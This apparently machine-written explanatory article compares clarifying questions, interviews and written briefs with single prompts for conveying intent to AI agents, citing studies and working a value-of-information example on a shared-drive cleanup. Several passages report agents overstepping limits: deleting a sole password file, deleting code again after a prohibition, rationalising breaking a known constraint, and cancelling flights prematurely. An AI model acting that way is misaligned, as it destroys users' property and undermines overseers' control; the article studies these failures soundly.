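# Telling AI agents what you want: clarifying questions, interviews and written briefs compared with a single prompt

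## What an agent has to understand about a request

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as editing files or sending email, over many steps. Users give agents tasks in ordinary language, and their messages nearly always leave out part of what they want. A user can try to supply the missing detail in one careful message. Alternatively, the agent can gather context first by asking questions, interviewing the user or agreeing on a written statement of the task with them. Experiments can partly answer whether this extra exchange helps the agent better understand what the user wants, and whether it is worth the user's time.

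### Agents, context windows and prompts

People in computing long argued over the word "agent". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thinks one definition may finally be accepted widely enough to be useful, which is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model reads the user's message and produces a request to use a tool, for instance to list the contents of a folder. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. These steps repeat until the model produces a closing message instead of a tool request.

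Most of these loops are short. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure three months earlier. If the agent misunderstands the request in the first minute of such a long run, the mistake affects the rest of the work.

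At any moment, a model can take into account only the text that fits in its context window. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* likens this to "working memory", as distinct from the mass of text the model learned from in training. In early 2026 the standard window for Claude models held 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Every message and tool result uses up some of the window. When it fills, the software may perform compaction, which automatically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary.

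An agent works from its training and its context window. If a fact about a particular user is in neither, and no tool can find it, the agent can only guess from what users generally want.

A single-shot prompt is one message, of any length, that has to contain everything the agent needs, because the agent then works without asking questions. Context-gathering is any exchange, before or during the work, meant to find out what the user wants. Three careful pages that someone writes alone are still a single-shot prompt if the agent starts work without replying.

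A clarifying question helps an agent decide between readings of a request. An elicitation interview is a planned series of questions that draws out goals and limits the user had not stated or thought of. Either can lead to a brief, a written statement of the task that the agent works from. Software developers usually call this a specification, or spec. Experiments on these methods often replace the person with a simulated user, a language model playing the user's part.

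### One request, five layers

Suppose a user writes to an agent, "Clear out the old files on the team's shared drive before Friday." The user needs room for a video upload but doesn't say so. They also don't say what "old" means, whether to delete or archive the files, or that there is one folder the agent must not touch. A colleague would already know most of this, which is one reason people don't write it down.

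The request is underspecified, meaning that with the available context it fits several courses of action that the user would not value equally. The request also leaves open whether to work through the folders alphabetically or by date, but the agent doesn't need to clarify this because the user doesn't care about the order.

Intent is what the user wants done, including the purpose behind the request and the limits on how the agent does it. In the shared drive example, intent can be separated into layers.

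| Layer | On the shared drive |
| --- | --- |
| Literal instruction | Clear out old files before Friday |
| Immediate wish | The particular result the user has in mind: these files and not those, in an archive or gone for good |
| Purpose | Enough free space for the video |
| Unstated standards | What a careful colleague does unprompted, such as checking whether a file is the only copy |
| Side constraints | Leave that one folder alone |

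A side constraint is a standing instruction about how the agent may do the task, such as "delete nothing until I confirm". Here the user has one in mind but has not stated it.

An agent can satisfy one layer of a request and fail the next. If it moves every old file into an archive folder on the same drive, it has followed the instruction but freed no space. An agent that knows the user needs space would avoid this mistake, and might also find one forgotten recording that takes up more room than thousands of documents. But it couldn't infer from that purpose which folder it must not touch. If that folder is large, knowing the purpose gives the agent more reason to empty it.

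Tests with similar requests suggest the example is fair. For *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which an agent should hold back, then examined 25 cases closely. In several, the right action depended on a verb with more than one practical meaning. "Clear", for example, could mean archive, delete, publish or resolve a notification. No model pointed out the ambiguity to the user. Some happened to choose a harmless reading, which Liu and colleagues call "safety-by-luck".

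In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues casually asked four agent products to tidy a folder of five files. Two were junk, but another held the only copy of the passwords to a live database, and three of the four products deleted that file. Unstated standards can also concern much smaller matters. In a scenario from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user wants fewer distractions while reading, and agents switch off the background sounds but never switch them back on.

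### Which of the user's wishes should count

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, draws finer distinctions than these in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He considers six answers to the question of what an AI system should align with, moving from each to the next because of the faults he finds.

The simplest is instructions, where the agent does what I tell it to do. The objection is that the agent may take the instructions too literally. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. Gabriel adds a case from software, in which researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

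An agent that follows the user's expressed intentions does what the user means, which is better than following instructions literally. Gabriel calls the difference between what users say and what they mean the "instruction-intention gap". He thinks closing it may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Clarifying questions, interviews and briefs are simpler ways to try to narrow the gap. But even understanding intentions perfectly would not always be enough, because people sometimes base their intentions on wrong or missing information. For example, a user may intend to delete a folder without knowing that a colleague opened it yesterday.

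An agent can observe a user's behaviour and infer preferences from it, but these "revealed preferences" are an incomplete guide to what the user wants. Many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and behaviour gives little evidence about situations that rarely arise. A user who has not deleted a file in five years may value the files or may never have got round to deleting them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) revisits Gabriel's list and reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, partly because people click on things that do them no good.

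Informed preferences are what I would want if I were rational and knew the facts. To act on them, the agent has to correct the wishes it observes, and Gabriel points out that a well-informed person can still want something harmful. Interests, meaning what is objectively best for me, rule out self-harm but allow too much, because clearing out my colleagues' files may well be in my interest. The remaining option is values, meaning that the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. Still, what the agent ought to do is a practical question on a team's drive, because the files belong to people who are not in the conversation.

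Most work on questions and briefs aims to help agents act on the user's expressed intentions. Informed preferences also matter whenever a question tells the user something new. For example, asking "A colleague opened this folder yesterday; delete it anyway?" may change what the user wants as well as reveal it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, lists five things the model should attend to when someone gives it a task. Immediate desires are the outcomes the person wants from this interaction, and Claude should read them "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. Final goals are the motives behind the request. A user who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole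 program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. Background desiderata are implicit standards, such as keeping the code in the same programming language. The remaining two are autonomy, which is the user's right to decide matters within their own purview even where Claude disagrees, and wellbeing, which covers the user's long-term flourishing.

The first three correspond closely to the immediate wish, the purpose and the unstated standards on the shared drive. Side constraints have no entry of their own and fit best under autonomy. According to the entry on background desiderata, the user might not mention these standards even when spelling out their final goals, which should worry anyone designing an interview. If the user with the shared drive is asked what they are trying to achieve, they will mention the video and not the standards.

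When a request is unclear, Askell and colleagues want Claude to find the most plausible reading without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. Deciding whether an ambiguity is genuine is the hard part and takes judgment. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of these aims.

### Misunderstanding, inability and disregard

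If the agent deletes the forbidden folder, it may have misunderstood the request, or understood it but made a mistake in the command. It may also have understood that the user had explicitly put the folder off limits and deleted it anyway.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes user complaints that seem to match each of these. One user lost years of teaching materials because Claude Code, while reorganising folders, deleted the files it couldn't categorise instead of archiving them. In another case, a stray slash in a deletion command wiped a Mac's home directory. A third user reported that the agent kept deleting a piece of code, and tried again immediately after being explicitly told not to. Sorting the complaints this way involves some guesswork, since a one-line complaint describes an outcome and the cause must be inferred.

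Questions and briefs supply information, so they help when the agent lacked it. They won't repair a faulty command, and an agent that ignores what it knows can ignore a brief too. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, uses a checklist that separates misunderstandings where the agent misread information it already had from those where it never had the information. If the user wrote "archive" and the agent deleted instead, a clarifying question would have asked for something already in the context window.

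One way to tell whether an agent misunderstood a limit or disregarded it is to write the limit down and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Qu and colleagues ran the same scenarios with and without a block of text stating what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. An agent indifferent to limits would have behaved much the same either way, so most of this overstepping looks like a failure to infer where the limits were. Qu and colleagues caution that an agent given the block may be matching its wording without working out any boundaries for itself, which is a serious problem for a benchmark but matters less to a user who wants to protect one folder.

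Written limits don't work on every model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) studies agents that exceed their mandate while pursuing the user's own goal. It distinguishes this from scheming, where a model pursues goals that diverge from the user's. After an explicit prohibition, two of the three models stopped the forbidden behaviour entirely and one continued. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in a few of their cases, where a model correctly identified a constraint and then rationalised breaking it. They propose separating "awareness failure" from "compliance failure" as a hypothesis for further work.

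It is unclear how often agents disregard instructions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for failures in how agents carried out delegated work, excluding cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. Of the 6,623 failures they found, 13.0% broke an explicit instruction. That figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents break instructions. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the most common failures on Reddit were not the ones those users had met most often. In some of the cases where an agent broke an instruction, it had probably misread the instruction rather than disregarded it.

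It can be hard to tell whether a user is asking for information or giving permission to act, even with the whole conversation available. In a test scenario from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a user asks which old files would free the most space, and the agent then gets a follow-up message urging it to clean one batch first and check later. The agent deletes files. The judge in the test rules this unsafe because the request was for a list of candidates to review, though many people would have read the follow-up as permission.

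### Why it matters more when the system acts

If a chatbot misreads the shared-drive request, the user gets some irrelevant advice about file storage, sees the mistake and rephrases. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents differ from earlier generative models in that "they can act". Liu and colleagues describe a traveller who wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The models they tested sometimes cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat was available. This left the traveller without a flight, even though the models then reported the problem accurately.

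Most misreadings by agents are probably fixable. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. But Anthropic used Claude to make these estimates from single calls in isolation, and a reversible action only gets reversed if somebody notices it in time.

Delegation makes failures harder to notice. According to Mittal and colleagues, the user hands over discretion at every stage: the agent interprets the task, chooses the actions and decides how to report on them. The users in their survey rated the most severe failures as the hardest to spot. If an agent emptied the wrong folder on the shared drive, it would most likely report that it had cleared out the old files before Friday, as requested. The user might not learn of the mistake until a colleague went looking for a missing file.

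## What a single prompt leaves out

The request to clear out the shared drive is twelve words long. Most people learned to write such requests by writing to colleagues.

### Why people say so little

Leaving things out is part of ordinary cooperation. According to the philosopher Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), people normally treat talk as a joint effort and expect each other to follow certain maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (the maxims of quantity), and they should be brief (a maxim of manner). Grice compares this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects to be handed four, not two or six.

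How much you need to say depends on what the listener already knows. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) call the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share their "common ground". Common ground can replace many words. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes an experiment in which one pair of partners took 54 words and six turns to agree which figure they were talking about. By the sixth round, they needed four words and two turns. A stranger who overheard only those four words would probably have been lost, and an agent starting a new session is in much the same position.

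Speakers also rely on the listener to help. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that speaker and listener try to minimise their combined effort, and it often takes less effort to say something incomplete and let the other person fix it. One of their speakers described a drawing as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the partner to confirm or correct it. A rough description like this works because the partner replies, but an agent given a single prompt starts work without replying first.

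Clark and Brennan point out that people writing letters or email can revise in private and keep nobody waiting, but that changing speakers takes more effort, so they try to do more in each turn. A message to an agent that will run for an hour involves the same trade-offs. But users type it into a chat box, so they plausibly write it as they would a chat message.

People who are new to a subject may also leave things out because they don't have the words for what they want. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three junior researchers spent two weeks asking a research agent questions from their own work, rewording each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information that the first one lacked. In 37% of those, the missing information included a precise technical term.

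Other requirements don't occur to the user. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give the example of a developer writing instructions for an AI travel adviser. The adviser should mention visas, but only for trips abroad. Developers usually write a short prompt, look at some outputs and add an instruction for each fault. A developer who tries only domestic trips won't notice that the visa warning is missing.

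### Four kinds of gap

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether programming and database agents know when to ask for help. The obstacles in its tasks are missing information (42%), ambiguous requests (36%) and contradictory information (22%). These percentages describe the test's makeup, so they don't show how common each obstacle is in real requests.

Missing information is a fact the agent needs but doesn't have. One database task is to find "overcrowded" schools, but neither the request nor the database defines the term. On the shared drive, the missing fact is the video's size.

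Ambiguous wording has several valid readings that lead to different results. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to "handle" some pending requests for payment. The agent pays them, although the user might have wanted to reject them or just see a list. The paper distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of the wording alone, from underspecification, which depends on both the wording and the context. The phrase "old files" is always ambiguous, but a request that uses it is no longer underspecified in that respect if the team has a written rule that files count as old after two years and the agent can read that rule.

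A user's demands can also contradict each other. One HiL-Bench query is for hydrocarbons that contain metals, but hydrocarbons by definition contain only carbon and hydrogen. The user with the shared drive would have the same problem if they wanted 200 gigabytes of free space but forbade any deletion and offered nowhere else to put the files. More facts won't resolve such contradictions, because the user has to give up one of the demands.

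Finally, the user may not have decided what they want. Suppose the drive holds last year's rejected drafts, and the user has never thought about whether anyone will want them again. If the agent asks "Keep or delete?", the user will reply, but may make up the answer on the spot. HiL-Bench has no category for undecided users, probably because a test needs a correct answer to grade against. They are one reason for longer interviews, which also have to cope with users who misstate the preferences they do have.

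### Ask, assume or carry on

An agent that meets one of these gaps can ask the user about it, state an assumption and proceed ("I've taken 'old' to mean untouched for two years"), or proceed without noticing the gap. The user can't tell an agent that missed the gap from one that noticed it and silently picked a reading.

Models differ in how they handle missing details. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, though some smaller ones did not. Qwen and Google models more often filled in missing details without asking or telling the user. In the paper's example, a traveller who depends on public transport books a room from an itinerary, then discovers that the itinerary was planned around having a car.

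In the paper's opening example, a user asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically. Claude asked which device it was, while GPT avoided having to ask or guess by giving instructions for several devices. Covering every interpretation works well for advice, but an agent may have to act on only one, since it can't, for example, both delete a folder and keep it.

### What vague questions do to research agents

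Deep research agents search the web and scholarly papers over many steps, then write a long report with citations. Developers mostly train and test them on complete questions. Wen and colleagues used the junior researchers' logs to study what people leave out of real questions. The most common omission was scope, such as the period, place or population (45% of the 176 cases), ahead of terminology and of preferences about the answer (33%).

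They then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets, and checked the results by hand. To see whether the edited questions looked natural, they asked another model to distinguish them from human-written ones. That model was right 58% of the time in one trial and 54% in another, little better than guessing.

Three agents answered both versions of each question. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch are fairly small models trained specifically for this work, and the third agent was GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every answer by how well it met the needs in the complete question, even when the agent received only the stripped version. The table gives the results for questions with scope, terminology and preferences all removed.

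| Agent | Test set | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | −62.8% |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% | −35.5% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | −43.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | −64.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% | −25.8% |
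| GPT-5.4 | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% | −45.4% |
| Tongyi | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | −60.2% |
| Tongyi | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% | −52.8% |
| Tongyi | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% | −40.0% |

In eight of the nine rows, the agent usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions far more often than the others, and it asked more often when more was missing. On ResearchQA, it asked in 1.7% of runs when only the scope had been removed from the question, and in 18.1% when everything had been removed.

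These cuts are severe because the rewriting model was instructed to remove all the important details. Smaller cuts lowered scores less. DR Tulu averaged 0.79 on complete ResearchQA questions, 0.62 on those without their scope and 0.29 on the fully stripped ones. Removing only the user's preferences often made no statistically significant difference.

Some of the loss was also unavoidable. One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. When the question didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A human expert couldn't have guessed the missing detail either. Other omissions didn't affect the score. For example, a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema got full marks with or without the severity.

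More worryingly, users had little sign that a report had answered the wrong question. In the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, vague questions did not significantly change the share of cited documents that supported the agents' claims. But when the question was vague, fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and more had no source in the question, earlier searches or retrieved documents. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents were falling back on what they had learned in training.

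In three of four conditions, scores fell more when the agent stated an assumption than when it noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues think the unnoticed gaps may have been milder, which would make the comparison unfair. The scoring also ignores the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can spot it and object. Nobody was there to answer the agents' questions, so the experiment measures how much missing information lowers the score, but not how much of that loss asking would recover.

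### Where real conversations go wrong

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers, at Stanford, wrote definitions, and a model at Anthropic used them to label each conversation. The researchers received totals for groups of similar conversations and never saw the conversations themselves.

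The model found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, from a vague request to a wrong answer, in 49.7% of conversations. In 18.8% of the conversations with friction, the cause was that the user said too little. In another 42.0%, the user said too little and the model then misread the request, and each problem made the other worse. In 38.6%, the friction came from the model alone, mostly because of limits on what it could do. These figures imply that an underspecified request contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations.

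Users were vague by default. The most common score was 2 on a six-point scale for precision of language. They took more care when more was at stake, but much of the extra effort seems to have gone into longer conversations. From the most trivial tasks to the most serious, precision rose by about a fifth, while the average conversation nearly doubled from 6.5 turns to 12.4.

When friction arose, users actively tried to fix it 78.7% of the time. They most often used direct repair, such as supplying a missing detail or correcting the model's output, and 61.8% of those conversations ended productively. Clarifying questions and other checks for misunderstanding did slightly better, at 67.1%. Challenging the model's reasoning (81.5%) and asking for a simpler output (80.3%) had the best results. Rewording the same request did less well, and 19.8% of the conversations where users tried it ended unproductively.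 This makes sense if the problem is a missing fact, because rewording doesn't supply one. But users chose their own repairs, and those who only reworded may have had harder problems.

"Productive" here means that the labelling model classified the friction as leading to clarification, refinement or learning. The researchers tuned their definitions on ten public conversations per question until all the labels were correct, but could not check the definitions against the Claude conversations. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of the project's questions worked well on public data but produced misleading categories on its own data. The exact percentages may therefore be somewhat inaccurate.

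The sample also excludes Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products, where a misreading can go unnoticed for much longer, so the repair rates probably don't apply to them.

### The case for the single prompt

An agent can fill many of these gaps without the user's help, so they don't prove that it should start by asking questions. An agent on the shared drive can see how much space is free, which files someone opened last week and whether a backup exists, and asking about any of these would waste the user's time. *Implicit Intelligence* tests this ability, using requirements that users leave unstated but that an agent can discover by looking. In one example, a user asks for old documents to be deleted to free up space, and a sensible agent would keep active projects and files with no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in only 48.3% of 205 scenarios. But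 the test excludes any scenario that all the models passed, so agents presumably do better on everyday requests, and stronger models have come out since.

Models also often meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of task and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for those that apply only under certain conditions, like the visa warning. When the requirement came from prompts that developers had already written, the models met it unprompted in 65.2% of cases. So developers were specifying much that the models would have done anyway, while the models were least reliable on the conditional requirements that developers were likely to overlook.

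Adding requirements to a prompt can make a model less likely to follow each one. The models that Yang and colleagues tested followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% when the prompt contained nineteen. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. Grice made a similar point about people, writing that surplus information may mislead them because they assume it is there for a reason. But leaving requirements out means relying on the model's defaults, which change. When a developer moved to a newer version of a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

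A wrong first attempt may also be the easiest way to find out what the user wants. Shao and colleagues found that people left most of the work to the AI in 58.7% of conversations about making presentation slides and 53.3% of those about converting documents. In tasks like these, the user's main contribution is the opening prompt, and mistakes are easy to catch and correct. A draft can replace a clarifying question, because a user who sees slides in the wrong order learns that the order mattered. People may find it easier to object to a draft than to answer questions about one that doesn't exist yet. This reasoning applies only when the mistake can be undone, which includes moving files to an archive folder but not emptying the only copy of that folder.

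The best argument for a single prompt is that it may already contain everything an interview would find. A user who has given agents the same job ten times knows what goes wrong, and can fit the purpose, the exceptions and the folder the agent must not touch on one page. The junior researchers' logs offer some support for this. Their agent treated every query as new, so each satisfactory answer came from a single self-contained prompt. The logs also leave out questions that worked the first time, which makes single prompts look worse than they were. But for the questions in the logs, the researchers usually learned what the prompt needed to include by reading an answer that didn't address what they wanted to know.

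## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

A question from the agent might have revealed the missing detail sooner. But every question takes the user's time, and if the user is at lunch, it can hold up the work for an hour. Decision theorists worked out how to weigh this trade-off in the 1960s, starting from the principle that an answer is worth something only if it could change what the agent does.

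### The value of an answer

The value of a question is the expected result of the best action after the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to agents built on language models. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) · maxₐ EU(a | y) − maxₐ EU(a)

VoI(q) is the value of the information from question q. Each y is a possible answer, P(y | q) is the probability that the user gives it, and Σ sums over all the answers. EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, which is the average of its scores under each reading of the request, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each reading is. EU(a | y) is the expected utility after the agent updates those probabilities based on answer y, and maxₐ takes the highest expected utility among the actions. The agent should ask only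 if VoI(q) is greater than c, the cost of asking.

Suppose the agent on the shared drive has found the old files, and the only open question is whether "clear out" means delete them or archive them on another disk. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to "delete" and 0.3 to "archive". The scores below are invented, but their order is realistic, since deleting files that someone wanted to keep is much worse than keeping files that nobody wanted.

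| | User meant "delete" (0.7) | User meant "archive" (0.3) | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete now | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| Archive now | 6 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Ask, then do as the user says | 10 | 10 | 10 |

"Delete" is the more likely reading, but archiving is the better choice if the agent can't ask. A reliable answer raises the expected score by 2.8, from 7.2 to 10. All of this gain comes from cases where the user wanted the files deleted and the agent would otherwise have archived them. Avoiding the −40 is not part of the gain, because an agent that did this calculation would not have risked deleting the files anyway.

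A less careful agent might act on the more likely reading and delete the files. Its expected score without asking is −5, so a reliable answer is worth 15 to it. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask, measures value this way, by the benefit to the agent that will continue the task rather than to an ideal decision-maker. By this measure, a question is worth nothing to an agent that would archive the files whatever the user replied.

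Suppose the team can restore deleted files, so that wrongly deleting them scores 5 instead of −40. Deleting then scores 8.5 on average, which makes it the best action without asking, and the value of the question falls to 1.5. If interrupting the user is as bad as losing 2 points, the agent should ask when deletion is permanent and delete without asking when the files can be restored.

A simple confidence threshold, such as "ask when less than 80% sure", can't make this distinction. If deletion is permanent and the cost of asking is 2, an agent that is 95% sure the user means "delete" should still ask, because the answer is worth 2.5. Under the 80% rule, it would delete without asking. If the team can restore the files, an agent that is only 70% sure shouldn't ask, but the rule would make it do so.

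Dong and colleagues tested this difference with a guessing game in which the agent had to identify either an animal, for 1 point, or a patient's disease, for 10. With the same penalty per question, the agent that calculated the value of asking kept asking about diseases for several rounds after an agent with a confidence threshold had stopped. When the penalty was 0.05 points per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with the value calculation and 3.65 with the best of the tuned alternatives. But at 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96 with the value calculation, while an agent that never asked scored 0. If its estimates were accurate, an agent using the calculation should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so the model had probably overestimated the value of its questions.

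Users also make mistakes when they answer. If deletion is permanent and the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the value of the question drops from 2.8 to 1.02. The agent should still follow the answer, because a user who says "delete" means it about 95% of the time. But if users were wrong more than about 16% of the time, the agent should archive the files whatever they said, so the question would have no value.

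If the agent can undo its first attempt, a correction from the user can take the place of a question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) treat a correction as another source of information. When they let simulated users correct answers from a small Llama model, their method needed fewer questions, and fewer questions and corrections combined, than the other methods they tried.

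### Why information gain is a different measure

Many methods choose questions by information gain, which is how much the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible reading of the request. If a request could mean either delete or archive, and the agent gives one reading a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, its uncertainty is 0.88 bits. A reliable answer to "Delete or archive?" removes all of it.

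That formula doesn't include the scores for right and wrong actions, so the question resolves 0.88 bits whether or not the team can restore deleted files. The agent could also ask whether to go through the folders alphabetically or by date. If it gives both answers equal probability, this question resolves a full bit, but the answer has no value because the drive ends up the same either way.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value |
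| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete or archive? Deletion is permanent | 0.88 | 2.8 |
| Delete or archive? The team can restore files | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Delete or archive? Deletion is permanent, one answer in ten is wrong | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Alphabetically or by date? | 1 | 0 |

*CLEAT* contains a general version of this example. The user's goal has two independent parts: a coin toss that decides which action succeeds, and a detail with K equally likely values that doesn't affect success. If K is greater than two, asking about the detail gives the agent more information than asking about the toss. But the agent still has to guess the toss, so its expected reward stays at one half, while asking about the toss would raise it to one.

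According to a short derivation by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the value of a question reduces to its information gain if the agent is rewarded only for being certain. They also compared the two measures by building two versions of the same agent that differed only in what they tried to maximise. On ambiguous factual questions, the Llama agent that maximised value reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 clarifying questions. The agent that maximised information gain asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The difference in correctness is slight, so the main benefit of maximising value was that users had fewer questions to answer.

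Information gain is still useful when nobody can score the outcomes, or when the agent is learning about a user for many later tasks. For example, a user's preferred order of folders might matter next month. But for a single task, an agent that tries to remove all its uncertainty will ask about things that make no difference.

### Assistance games

The calculation assumes that the agent is trying to maximise the user's score and not some goal of its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this assumption in a version of what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows what that is, but the robot begins only with a probability for each possibility. The robot will get more reward if it finds out what the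 human wants, so it has a reason to ask questions, and the human has a reason to teach it. The designer doesn't have to add either as a separate goal.

A human may teach a robot best by acting differently than they would alone. In one of their examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two staples. But a robot that took this as a sign of a strong preference would make 90 more staples. Those would be worth 45.9, while 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 and shows the robot that both matter. Similarly, a user who explains a preference that a colleague would never need to hear puts in extra effort at the start to get a better result from the agent.

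*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the same reasoning to a robot that can act at once or give a human the chance to switch it off. The paper shows that the robot has a positive incentive to leave the decision to the human if the robot is uncertain what the human wants and the human is somewhat rational. An agent that asks "Delete these 400 files?" and waits for a reply is in much the same position.

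Both conditions matter. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. A robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it isn't much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the off switch working only if it is uncertain. Similarly, the question on the shared drive loses its value as the agent becomes certain of the reading or the user's answers become unreliable.

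These results concern small games that researchers can solve. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that work on assistance games had stayed in simple settings, partly because the decision problems quickly become intractable. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game, in which the assistant sees only the human's actions.

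Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also start from an assistance game, but use a language model to approximate the parts that are too hard to calculate. For factual questions, the model writes five guesses at what the user means and rates how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts five clarifying questions and simulates the user's reply to each one under each guess. It estimates how good its answer would be after each reply, compares that with answering now, and subtracts a penalty for the messages. In a test on cooking tasks, a version of this method satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions on those tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

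### Teaching agents to ask

Simulating 25 replies before every decision takes a lot of compute. Other researchers train or prompt a model to ask useful questions without repeating the whole calculation.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reward questions that help a model identify the user's goal. They add a small second model, the clarifier, to an agent that handles customer-service tasks. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier reads the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent.

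In training, the clarifier proposes several questions at the same point in a conversation, and a simulated user answers each one. The simulated user reveals details only in reply to a specific, relevant question, because otherwise a vague "Can you tell me more?" would score as well as a good question. Each question's reward is how much the exchange increases the probability the clarifier assigns to a written statement of the user's true goal. Asking nothing scores zero, so a question that only adds confusion scores worse than no question. Training then makes the clarifier more likely to ask the questions that scored best in each group.

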